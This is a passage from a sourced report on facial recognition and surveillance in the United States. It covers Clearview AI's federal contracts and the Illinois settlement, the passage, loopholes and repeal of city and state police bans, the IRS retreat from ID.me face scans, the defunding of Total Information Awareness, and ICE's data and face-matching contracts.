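The federal government bought from Clearview throughout these disputes. The table combines federal purchasing records with figures that Biometric Update reported. It omits deals with no published price.

| Date | Agency | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ICE | $224,000 |
| 2021 | ICE | $2.3 million |
| December 2021 | FBI | $18,000 |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | U.S. Marshals Service | $95,000 in three payments |
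| September 2024 | ICE | Up to about $1.1 million |
| June 2025 | Customs and Border Protection | $45,000 in two orders |
| September 2025 | ICE | $3.75 million, up to $9.2 million with options |
| February 2026 | Customs and Border Protection | $225,000 |

ICE's 2024 order was smaller than its 2021 order, and the big increase in its purchases came during the Trump administration's expansion of immigration enforcement. The agency's demand seems to have followed its priorities much more closely than Clearview's reputation.

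ICE bought the 2025 licenses without competition, on the grounds that only one supplier would do. USAspending, the government's public spending database, lists their purposes as identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and investigating assaults on officers. Before the award, ICE's paperwork had mentioned "a broad range of investigations." 404 Media questioned the agency's claims about assaults. The first year ended on September 4, 2026, and it isn't publicly clear whether ICE took up its option for a second.

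Biometric Update reported that the order coincided with Midway Blitz, a large immigration operation in the Chicago area. Illinois had passed the country's strongest biometric privacy law, and its own police could not use Clearview, but the ACLU settlement left federal agents free to use it there. The opt-out still protected Illinois residents who had used it.

Customs and Border Protection first placed one order each for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane, Washington, and Yuma, Arizona. In 2026 it bought 15 licenses for its National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units. According to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*, the contract required Clearview to help with any privacy review, but the agency had not published one that covered the tool. The contract also left unclear whether Clearview or the agency would keep the searches.

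Congress had little occasion to notice the agency's Clearview licenses. It gave the agency $315 million for "targeting operations" in 2026, and the licenses cost less than a tenth of one percent of that. A member who wanted to block them would first have had to find them in a procurement notice.

Other agencies renewed or sought Clearview subscriptions in 2026. Army special operations renewed a five-user subscription for up to four years. In June the State Department was moving to buy licenses for police in Colombia, according to Biometric Update's *State Department moves to buy Clearview AI licenses for Colombia police*. In September the Bureau of Indian Affairs published a notice seeking six Clearview accounts, without competitive bidding, for missing-person cases. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau's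 officers had already been using the service for months, so objections made in response to the notice came too late to prevent the first searches.

Local police outside Illinois can also buy access, but there is no public total for their purchases, which are scattered across many local budgets.

### Public pictures and solved crimes

Clearview's main defense is that it collects only what anyone can see on the open web. Hamilton gave this some weight. The plaintiffs did not accuse the company of hacking or trickery, and the objectors had not named a statute that its current business clearly violates. Clearview also made a First Amendment argument. The ACLU and its partners replied that BIPA does not directly regulate speech, but the two sides settled before the courts reached a final decision on the question.

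Critics answer that posting a picture is different from agreeing to be searchable. Someone who posts a wedding photograph online shows it to visitors of one page. Clearview's face templates link it to the other pictures of the guests that the company has collected, including pictures the guests never saw, and a police officer can search for them with a single frame of video. BIPA also distinguishes a photograph from a scan of a face.

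The company's other defense is that its searches solve crimes. The trial judge in the class action accepted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused. A web search can also identify people police have never arrested, such as a child in an abuse video or a missing adult, whom a search of arrest photographs would miss. But the judge also worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity. As with San Diego's plate readers, a list of solved cases doesn't show what the tool added. Even proof that the tool works wouldn't settle the argument, because critics object to making everyone searchable in order to find a few people.

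### Why the Illinois law did more than the bad press

The 2020 exposure embarrassed Clearview in front of all its customers, but the ones that disappeared in the United States were private companies, which are also the ones BIPA covers. The settlement refers to the period "before Clearview ceased" giving them access, so their access had ended by May 2022, while the Illinois suits were pending. The injunction made that change permanent.

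Dropping those customers also gave Clearview a legal defense. BIPA exempts contractors while they work for state or local government, and Clearview stated in the settlement that it was operating under an exemption. It could hardly have said so while also selling to Macy's. Retailers care more about bad publicity than police departments do, which may explain part of the difference. Clearview has published no figures for its private sales, so giving them up may also have lost it little revenue. But without the injunction, it could have returned to retailers once public attention faded.

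The threat of damages gave the plaintiffs their leverage. At BIPA's minimum of $1,000 a person, damages for 225,000 Illinois plaintiffs would have equaled Clearview's entire 2024 valuation, and the state has more than 12 million residents. As EPIC's *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022) pointed out, the plaintiffs did not need a regulator to bring the case. They could also sue in American courts, which can enforce their orders against an American company. European law covers more of Clearview's conduct because it applies to collecting the images, whoever the customer is, but European regulators had no comparable way to enforce it.

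Because a large claim is worth only what the defendant can pay, the lawyers accepted a stake in the business they were suing. In April 2026 the same appeals court ruled that Illinois's 2024 limit of one recovery per person applies to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The ruling weakens the threat of damages in cases where a company scanned the same people many times.

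The ban on sales to Illinois police and the screening of Illinois photographs are both due to end on May 11, 2027. The groups that sued promised not to sue again over the same practices if Clearview keeps to the deal. Once the ban expires, they can ask the court to release them from that promise over sales to Illinois police, but only if a new law restricts those sales. Unless Illinois passes such a law or someone else sues successfully, Clearview will be able to offer its database to the state's police departments again.

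## How bans on police facial recognition passed, and how some were repealed or worked around

Clearview's agreement not to serve Illinois police came from a settlement and ends on a fixed date. Other places tried to stop police from using facial recognition by passing laws, which usually have no end date. About two dozen state and local governments restricted the technology between 2019 and 2021, according to *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), a Reuters article in Insurance Journal. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their laws in 2022, and by then police elsewhere had found ways around theirs.

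### San Francisco and the cities that followed

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first city ban on May 14, 2019. Supervisor Aaron Peskin had proposed it in January as part of a wider law. Police Magazine explained that the law would also require agencies to get public input and the board's approval before buying plate readers, body cameras and other investigative technology. The ban could not remove residents' faces from databases that other agencies ran. Fortune (2019) cited a 2016 Georgetown Law study that found one in two Americans was already in a database that some police force could search.

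Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, soon followed. Roughly 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more passed them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. No city passed one in 2022 or 2023.

Many of the 2020 bans followed the protests over George Floyd's murder by Minneapolis police that May. In June, the New York Times reported the first known false arrest linked to facial recognition, of a Black man in Detroit. Austin, Texas, passed its ban the same month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM also limited their facial recognition sales to police that month. "The outcry was so great in that moment," Chris Harris of the Austin Justice Coalition, a civil rights group, told the Washington Post (MacMillan, 2024). He said the community had been discussing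 such reforms for years.

Minneapolis passed its ban in early 2021. A campaigner there told Vice that before the summer of 2020 it would have been harder to persuade an average middle-aged white resident. According to the same article, around half of Americans trusted police to use facial recognition. The bans passed because councils were unusually willing to restrain the police, and that willingness did not last. Flock's opponents had more public support in 2026 than the campaigners for these bans had.

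Vermont barred nearly all police use of facial recognition in October 2020, then exempted software used in child sexual exploitation cases the next year. Virginia restricted its use by local police in 2021. Maine restricted its use by most government agencies that year but let police request searches from the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau for serious crimes.

### Buying, using, and using someone else's results

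Bans on police facial recognition vary in scope. The narrowest only stop a police department from buying or running the software. Others also bar officers from using results that someone else obtained, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses. EFF argued from the start that bans should cover results obtained by others, because officers could otherwise ask someone else to run a search for them.

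| What the law forbids | What it may leave open | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A city agency buying or running the software | Results from other governments' systems | Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison, Alameda |
| The above, plus obtaining or using results from others | Emergencies, or tips that police did not request | Austin, New Orleans (2020) |
| Government use, plus use by businesses open to the public | Uses needed to comply with federal, state or local law | Portland, Oregon |

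Pittsburgh's ordinance expressly exempts databases and technology that another government entity operates. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials had acknowledged such loopholes. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept a match from another police force but not from a business, while the chief in neighboring Northampton thought both were acceptable. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed with the chief, pointing out that Northampton's law forbids spending any city resources on the technology, including an officer's time.

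Businesses had more to lose in Portland than elsewhere because the proposed ban covered them too. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, and a local business group wanted exceptions for banks, hotels, shops and airlines. The council kept businesses in the ban. That may be why Amazon's Ring excluded the city when it launched its facial recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in 2025.

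### The evidence on race, and how it changed

Campaigners' most effective argument was that the software misidentified some groups of people more often than others. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these products, found that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Ten national civil rights groups still relied on the finding in May 2022, in EPIC's *NOLA Coalition Letter Supporting FRT Ban* (2022).

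The figure of 100 describes the worst software, but a much smaller difference can still matter in a large search. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons for one group and once in a million for another. A search of ten million photographs of people from the suspect's own group will return, on average, one wrong candidate for a suspect in the first group and ten for a suspect in the second. A detective choosing from the second list has many more chances to arrest an innocent person.

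By May 2024, MacMillan had counted at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition search. In one case, the search matched Robert Williams's driver's license photograph to grainy footage of a theft from a Detroit watch store. When Williams denied being the thief, an officer replied that the computer said he was.

Later tests weakened the argument but did not settle it. Reuters reported in 2022 that NIST had found large improvements across the industry, and that the Department of Homeland Security had found little variation by skin tone or gender. In the same month as the Homeland Security results, the General Services Administration, which oversees federal contractors, reported that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans. These results can all be right, because the agencies ran different tests,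 and failing to match someone with their own photograph is a different error from matching them with a stranger's.

Campaigners who had relied on error rates had a weaker case once the software improved. Some also had arguments that didn't depend on accuracy. Marvin Arnold, an organizer with the New Orleans group Eye on Surveillance, told the city council in 2020 that the software's bias came from systemic racism, which no technical fix would cure. Arnold also said the main issue was that the police had lied for years about using it. Accurate software also makes it easier to follow someone around a city, but it had been easier to win by arguing that the software made mistakes.

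### Searches borrowed from other departments

Austin's resolution covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the software, with exceptions for imminent danger that require the city manager's approval. Austin officers still got results through police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who had a Clearview subscription. One Leander officer became known in Austin as someone who could run a face. MacMillan obtained emails showing at least 13 searches between May 2022 and January 2024. Austin officers explicitly asked for six, and Leander police sent results for the other seven without a clear request. One Austin officer wrote back, "That's him! Thank you very much." Austin's police department said it had never authorized the searches and would review them.

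San Francisco's police reported asking outside agencies for five facial recognition searches in 2020 and 2021, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman acknowledged that the requests violated the ordinance. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman wouldn't say whether it had disciplined any officers.

Police can also get around a ban without requesting a search. They circulate a suspect's picture to neighboring departments, one of which may run it through its own software and send back a name. A 2020 San Francisco gun case involved a match from a regional intelligence center that the ban doesn't cover. The police said officers had already recognized the suspect. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that such bulletins were a common way around the ban. The police called his claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory."

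These counts are minimums, since they come from records that police disclosed or reporters obtained. Officers seldom mention facial recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it, so defendants may not know about an illegal search they could challenge. The Markup described arrests of protesters in Miami for which police reported only that they had used "investigative means."

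Ricky Burgess, then a Pittsburgh council member, predicted most of this in 2020. Burgess warned that the city was already using facial recognition through the state and said the proposed ban was "simply for window dressing," but voted for it under protest. A ban that allows borrowed searches can produce displacement, as defined earlier, though on a smaller scale than if the department had its own subscription.

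### Virginia replaces its ban after one year

The push for Virginia's ban began when the Virginian-Pilot newspaper found that gang detectives in Norfolk had used Clearview's app without city leaders' knowledge. Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic state delegate, responded with a bill to stop local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition without permission. No lawmaker voted against it at first, and police offered little resistance, according to PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*. Aird was surprised by how easily it passed.

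Two details made the law easier to undo. Aird's original version would have let each local government decide whether to allow the technology. The Progress-Index (2021) reported that Ryan McDougle, a Republican senator, won an amendment that moved the decision to the state legislature. A single vote there could therefore reopen the technology to every police department in Virginia. The law also exempted the state police, who continued to compare faces with a database of arrest photographs.

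The ban took effect in July 2021, and in March 2022 the legislature voted to replace it. Scott Surovell, a Democratic senator, and Jay Leftwich, a Republican delegate, sponsored the new bill. Some lawmakers said they had meant the ban only as a pause. The industry had little say in 2021, but its lobbyists came better prepared in 2022. The Security Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Clearview and Motorola Solutions, backed the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the governor to sign it.

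Supporters of the Virginia bill based their public safety case on particular crimes. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) listed a serial murderer known as the "shopping cart killer" and a killing at a Falls Church cash machine, both after the ban. Supporters argued that the software could have given detectives leads, but nobody could show that it would have. Although the bill came during a wider rise in crime, the association gave no statewide rate to show that the ban had made Virginia more dangerous.

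Leftwich's best argument was that the old law left the state police free to use the technology. "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?" Leftwich asked the House. The bill passed with votes from both parties, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. McDougle, who had written the amendment that centralized the decision, voted no and called the technology dangerous. The ACLU of Virginia opposed the bill, and the state branch of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, also raised concerns. Nearly 900 people emailed Governor Glenn Youngkin to ask for a veto. The bill became law on April 27 with changes that the ACLU of Virginia called inconsequential.

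The new law lets police use facial recognition for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a witness or a body. It bars live tracking of people in public, and police can't cite a match when they ask a judge for a warrant. An operator who runs an unauthorized search commits a misdemeanor. The software must score at least 98% on a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups.

That last rule turned the opponents' main argument into a purchasing requirement. It is weaker than it sounds because a product can find the right person 98% of the time when that person is in the database and still return wrong candidates when the person isn't. The trade association itself acknowledged that NIST had not designed its tests to certify an accuracy standard.

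The 2022 law let local police use facial recognition again, but it also set rules for the state police, whom the ban had never covered. Aird, who had left the legislature by then, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. Aird told Reuters about the change, "it's progress, but I don't know."

### New Orleans, from a ban to live alerts

New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that the department had been getting searches through the Louisiana State Police and the FBI. Shaun Ferguson, the police superintendent, said he had not known. Emails released to the ACLU showed that detectives had an established procedure for requesting the searches.

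Jason Williams, a New Orleans council member, had drafted an ordinance with Eye on Surveillance, whose campaign included a public walk to point out cameras. The draft required approval and regular reports for the city's whole surveillance system and banned plate readers. The council removed those parts and passed the rest 6–1 on December 17, 2020, when murders were at their lowest in decades. The ordinance banned facial recognition, predictive policing, cell-site simulators (devices that imitate phone towers) and software that tracks people by their clothing or build. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), the ban also covered results from others, but police could still use evidence if no city official had generated it, asked for it or known that someone was producing it.

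Murders in New Orleans had risen again by 2022. The city had 145 in the first half of the year, the highest rate of any large American city. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and several civic and business groups pushed to repeal the ban on police facial recognition, arguing that a depleted force needed every tool. Council member Eugene Green introduced a broad repeal in February, withdrew it in June and then introduced a narrower one, which the council passed 4–2 on July 21.

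During the debate, Lesli Harris, a council member who voted no, asked a police sergeant how often officers had used the technology before the ban and with what result. The sergeant didn't know. "You have no data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works," Harris replied, according to Myers in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. The council reversed the ban anyway, persuaded by the number of murders. Amendments that would have required a judge's review and kept the technology out of abortion cases failed without the vote of a seventh member, Helena Moreno, who was absent with COVID-19 symptoms.

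New Orleans's 2022 ordinance lists 39 crimes that police can investigate with facial recognition. Detectives must first exhaust other methods and get a supervisor's approval. They send a still picture to a state center in Baton Rouge, where at least two examiners must agree on a match. The ordinance also requires reports to the council. Investigators complained that the process was slow. From October 2022 to the spring of 2025, the process helped produce one arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

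Meanwhile, officers were using a faster system run by Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on private property. Since early 2023, software has checked every face that passes about 200 of those cameras against a watch list. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The council had not allowed this kind of live tracking, and the Post knew of no precedent in any major American city. Project NOLA has claimed a role in at least 34 arrests. The Post found that none of the cases it examined had appeared in the department's reports to the council.

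The investigation of a stolen cellphone shows how the system worked. A detective sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. Project NOLA searched older footage for the same clothes, found a clearer view of the suspect's face and used it to get a possible name. The detective compared that name with photographs on social media, then obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police credited Lagarde's help in their report but didn't mention facial recognition.

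Some officials thought this was legal because the city neither owned nor paid for the cameras. One was Jason Williams, who had helped write the 2020 ban and was now district attorney. Williams argued that a call from Lagarde was "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window." That comparison fits a tip nobody requested, but not the cellphone case, in which the detective went to Lagarde for help.

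Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the app alerts in April 2025, two months after the Post began requesting records and a month before it published. Kirkpatrick supported live facial recognition but wanted the city to run it, saying that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise." A proposal to authorize the private system came before the council that summer, but the council put off a decision in September and the bill did not advance.

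Critics such as Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana feared that federal or state officials could take over a city-run system, a real worry as immigration enforcement grew in the area. "I think we've defaulted to a private model," she told NPR in *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Supporters of that model include Tim Blake, a French Quarter bar owner who hosts a camera and says the staff feel safer.

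During the pause, Project NOLA's staff kept passing tips to police by phone, text and email. In December 2025 police regained remote access to the cameras, though the live face alerts remained off. Stanley (2026), who works for the ACLU, reports in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 to locate suspects, citing emails that a privacy researcher obtained. When the researcher complained, the department answered that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley presumes that the practice continues. The emails show it only up to November, but the department's narrow definition gives it little reason to have stopped since.

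### Britain's live cameras after a court defeat

British police have used live facial recognition far more openly. London's force parks vans in busy places, scans passersby and stops people who match a watch list. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used a similar system unlawfully, because the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras, and because it had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

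The court faulted the rules but didn't forbid the technology, so police could write better rules and keep using it. Big Brother Watch's *Mass facial recognition operation paused in US city* (2025), from a British civil liberties group, called Britain the only democracy using live recognition extensively. London's police say their program has never led to a false arrest. Big Brother Watch objects that the program makes everyone a suspect and forces people the software misidentifies to prove who they are.

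### Laws that require a vote first

More American cities have passed surveillance oversight ordinances than the attention given to bans might suggest. New York became the fourteenth city with one, after Seattle, Nashville, Madison, San Francisco and others, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills*. These ordinances don't forbid facial recognition, but they usually require a department to publish a report on the technology's likely impact and a policy for its use, then get the council's approval and report every year. San Diego's also lets residents sue over violations.

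Compliance depends on police departments disclosing what technology they have. The searches that other agencies ran for San Francisco police became public because the department listed them in a required annual report. New Orleans police left live facial recognition alerts out of their reports, and San Diego police bought Flock's Nova platform without submitting it for review. New York's law requires police to publish their policies but doesn't let the council veto purchases. *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026) says the city's police systems were paid for and adopted without the oversight that cities usually require.

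San Francisco voters weakened the city's ordinance in March 2024. Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed put on the ballot, lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the supervisors. By then officers may depend on the tool, and supervisors who want to remove it may face police claims that it is solving crimes. The measure did not end the facial recognition ban, which MacMillan described as still in force two months later.

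Other cities are still adopting these laws. In August 2026 the council in Urbana, Illinois, passed an ordinance requiring its approval for new police technology and databases.

### How many bans remain, and what they have done

About 20 local bans on police facial recognition probably remain. In May 2024, the Security Industry Association counted 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use. No comparable count exists for late 2026, and bans or repeals during the year may have changed the total. In 2025, the association found that four states, and at least 19 cities in other states, barred live facial recognition. This restriction is narrower than a full ban, and Virginia's law also includes it.

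States have mostly moved toward setting conditions on police facial recognition instead of banning it. Fifteen limited police use by the end of 2024, according to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025). Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police uses, and Maryland allows searches only for serious crimes. These laws allow police more than a ban does, but they may be easier to defend after a murder because they already permit a search for the killer.

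The known workarounds suggest that bans reduce searches even when officers break them. The known searches number 13 in Austin and five in San Francisco. By contrast, a retired police major told Virginia legislators that Northern Virginia agencies had used the technology in thousands of cases before the state's ban. This comparison is rough because the periods and places differ, and officers who break a rule have reason to hide it. Still, a detective who has to email a friend in another town will probably search less often than one with an account.

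The bans' effect on crime is harder to judge. Virginia's ban lasted only a year. The New Orleans council lifted its ban when murders were near a peak, and violent crime later fell to historic lows, as it did in much of the country. Because cities without a repeal had the same decline, a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. By the spring of 2025, the procedure the council approved had helped with only one arrest, too few to explain a noticeable part of the decline.

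## Federal surveillance programs that were dropped, moved or kept

A city can ban its own police from using facial recognition, but federal agents can still use it there. To stop a federal program, opponents have to persuade the agency's leaders, the White House, Congress or a judge. In early 2022, it took them less than three weeks to get the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to drop a plan to require face scans. In 2003, they persuaded Congress to stop funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining program, but parts of it continued at another agency under new names. Campaigns against the tools that immigration agencies bought in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have ended any of the main contracts by December 2026.

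### The IRS and its face scans

In November 2021 the IRS announced that taxpayers would have to use a new sign-in process for its online accounts starting in summer 2022. The process relied on ID.me, a company that also verified identities for other federal and state services, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS backs away from facial recognition*. An applicant photographed an identity document and took a selfie, and software checked whether the faces matched. If it couldn't confirm a match, the applicant could join a video call with an ID.me employee.

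The plan attracted little attention until January 2022, when the security journalist Brian Krebs described trying to sign up. Readers asked Krebs who would have access to their data, why ID.me would store it indefinitely after the check, and what would happen if someone broke into the company's systems. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, then damaged the company's case by contradicting himself. He said it compared each selfie only with the applicant's own document, but admitted two days later that it also searched selfies against a collection of other faces to catch people applying under several names. Such searches can link strangers by mistake.

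Members of both parties objected. Thomson Reuters' *Under Pressure from Congress, The IRS won't use Facial Recognition* reports that Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee complained to the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, on February 3. On February 7 the committee's Democratic chairman, Ron Wyden of Oregon, urged the Treasury Department and the IRS to reconsider, and four House Democrats also sent a letter. That same day the IRS (2022) announced that it would stop using an outside company's facial recognition for new accounts.

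The IRS could drop the requirement easily because it had not yet taken effect. People use an online account to look up their tax records or arrange payments, but they can file a return and pay what they owe without one. The IRS also had a substitute, since ID.me employees were already verifying some people by video. If it had kept the plan, it would have faced a fight with both parties in the middle of filing season, while it was asking Congress for more money.

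The evidence that public pressure caused this decision is stronger than it is for Ring, which cited engineering time when it ended its partnership with Flock. The price and the software hadn't changed since November, and Rettig acknowledged the public's concerns in the announcement.

The IRS dropped its face scan requirement before it took effect but kept the vendor, ID.me. The IRS announced that from February 21, taxpayers could open an account through a live interview with ID.me, without providing any biometric data. They could still choose to take a selfie, and the IRS said ID.me would now have to delete the images. Many people probably chose the selfie because it was quicker than waiting for an interviewer. Taxpayers were still signing in through ID.me in 2025.

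### How Congress defunded Total Information Awareness

The September 11 hijackers left traces in ordinary records, such as plane tickets and flight school enrollments, that nobody connected in time. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, opened an office to build software that could connect such records. The office's main program was Total Information Awareness (TIA).

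The researchers wanted to search government and commercial databases together, including travel, financial, medical and phone records. Software would pull names, places and events out of the results and look for links among them. Analysts would write scenarios of how terrorists might prepare an attack, and the system would look for people whose records resembled one of these scenarios. A prototype would combine these tools.

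Total Information Awareness (TIA) would have searched everyone's records for suspects, whereas police normally identify a suspect before seeking that person's records. If the software had wrongly flagged one adult in a thousand, it would have pointed investigators to more than 200,000 innocent Americans.

DARPA's choice of director and seal made the program easy to attack. The director, John Poindexter, had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him of deceiving Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court overturned the verdict. The office's seal showed an eye on top of a pyramid, facing the globe. After newspapers described the program in November 2002, civil liberties groups and conservative organizations campaigned against it together.

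In January 2003, Wyden and Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, offered an amendment to a large spending bill, and the Senate adopted it without a dissenting vote. The amendment required DARPA to explain the program to Congress and barred its use on Americans unless Congress approved. DARPA delivered its explanation in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. In July, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Byron Dorgan, publicized a project from the same office that would have let traders bet on events such as assassinations in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day, and Poindexter resigned in August.

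Congress cut off TIA's funding in September through the annual defense spending bill. Republicans controlled both houses, and President Bush, also a Republican, signed the bill. Bush could have vetoed a separate ban on TIA, but vetoing the whole military budget during the Iraq war to save one research program would have made little sense.

### What became of its parts

An exception in the 2003 law let agencies continue work on certain counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex to the bill, as long as they used the tools only abroad or against people who weren't American citizens.

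In February 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported in *TIA Lives On* (Harris, 2006) that two of the program's main components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters. The prototype meant to join the tools together became "Basketball," and Genoa II, software to help analysts and decision makers anticipate attacks, became "Topsail."

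Harris had documents to support this. A Defense Department list of agreements showed that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004, a year after Congress acted. The list described Basketball in the same words as the 2002 contract for the TIA prototype. Salon (2006) reported that a contractor's employee had emailed colleagues, "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion."

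At a Senate hearing earlier that month, Wyden had asked intelligence leaders whether Poindexter's projects had moved. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, offered to answer in a closed session. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On* replayed the exchange.

The new names hid the work from the public, but the agencies may not have defied Congress, since some members had approved the exception and could read the annex. Harris also didn't show that anyone had built the nationwide search of Americans' records that had alarmed people in 2002. Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, tied the transfer to the NSA's warrantless surveillance, which had become public two months before Harris's article. But the two components were analytical software,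 and their transfer doesn't establish whose data the NSA put into them. This was at least a displacement of the tools, but it is still unclear whether the monitoring moved with them.

### What immigration agencies bought in 2025 and 2026

Palantir, a data analysis company, has supplied ICE since at least 2014, when the Obama administration gave it a $41 million contract for a system called Investigative Case Management, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025). ICE uses the system to track people's personal and criminal records.

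On April 11, 2025, ICE added the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS, to that arrangement. ICE wanted it to help choose whom to arrest first, track in near real time who was leaving the country voluntarily, and manage each case from identification to deportation. ICE's official notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), cited urgency as the reason for skipping competition. ICE published the notice six days after signing, so opponents had no chance to object beforehand.

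The table lists the main orders for which federal records give a date and a price.

| Date | Supplier | What the government ordered | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11, 2025 | Palantir | ImmigrationOS prototype | About $30 million |
| September 25, 2025 | PenLink | Cobweb and Tangles, which search the web and social media | $2.3 million for a year |
| February 12, 2026 | Palantir | Agreement covering the whole Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Up to $1 billion by February 2031 |
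| April 30, 2026 | Palantir | ICE's deportation case system | $86.3 million for a year |
| May 20, 2026 | Flywheel Data, a reseller | 25 licenses for Babel Street, with links that feed location and identity data into ICE's case systems | $10.3 million for a year, up to $56.9 million by May 2031 |

ICE's purchases from Clearview AI were in addition to these. Adding the amounts together would count the April 2026 order twice, because it counts toward the $1 billion ceiling. The ceiling is the most DHS can spend under the agreement, and DHS owed Palantir nothing when it signed, according to the entry in the government's contract database, FPDS (2026). The agreement sets terms under which the department's agencies can place orders, and Palantir was the only company that made an offer. DHS signed it the same day Ring dropped Flock.

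The older case management order had grown to $150.7 million by April 2026, according to a copy of the spending record published by Voidly (2026). ICE placed the $86.3 million order four days before the older one was due to expire. The agency has since moved more work to Palantir. In October 2026 it cancelled a $5 million to $10 million competition for a system that tracks visa screening and chose Palantir's software without giving a price or schedule (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*).

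Much of the data in the case systems comes from companies that collect it for other purposes. Babel Street sells social media and location data. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE also planned to pay millions of dollars for records from the data broker LexisNexis and load them into a Palantir system. A DHS notice for another office's purchase of Tangles described a single product that searches social media and the dark web, maps people's social networks and finds locations. *ICE's Cobweb and Tangles license award* (2026) pointed out that the public record of ICE's own PenLink order does not name Webloc, PenLink's tool for searching phone locations, so it doesn't prove that ICE bought that capability.

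By December 2026 ICE was also monitoring online criticism of itself. It had asked contractors to watch nine social media platforms in real time and log negative comments daily, then gave the company Amivero an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). People who campaign online against the agency's surveillance may therefore appear in its logs.

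### Face recognition on officers' phones

ICE officers use the phone app Mobile Fortify to scan a person's face, take a contactless fingerprint or photograph an identity document. The phone sends the image to Customs and Border Protection, whose software compares it with government records and returns possible matches with names and other details. ICE has used the app since May 20, 2025. The public learned of it a month later from a leaked email that told deportation officers to use it on people they could not identify, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025).

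ICE put the Mobile Fortify app into use before finishing the checks meant to show whether it was safe. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 classed the app as "deployed" and "high-impact" but listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and appeals process as still in progress.

Those checks matter because the app may be poorly suited to the job. According to a summary in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, records reviewed by Wired showed that its makers had not designed it to identify people reliably on the street, and one estimate put its use at more than 100,000 times. Airport officials use a fixed camera in good light and can compare the picture with the passengers they expect, but officers on a sidewalk have neither advantage.

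ICE also planned to give a similar app to local police, potentially to more than a thousand agencies, according to a DHS document obtained by 404 Media and discussed in Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (June 2026). The app would search more than 250 million records and display an instruction either not to detain the person for ICE or to contact ICE with a reference code. A police department that had never bought face recognition could then use the federal government's, and a council that wanted to stop it would have no vendor contract to cancel.

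### Letters, bills and lawsuits

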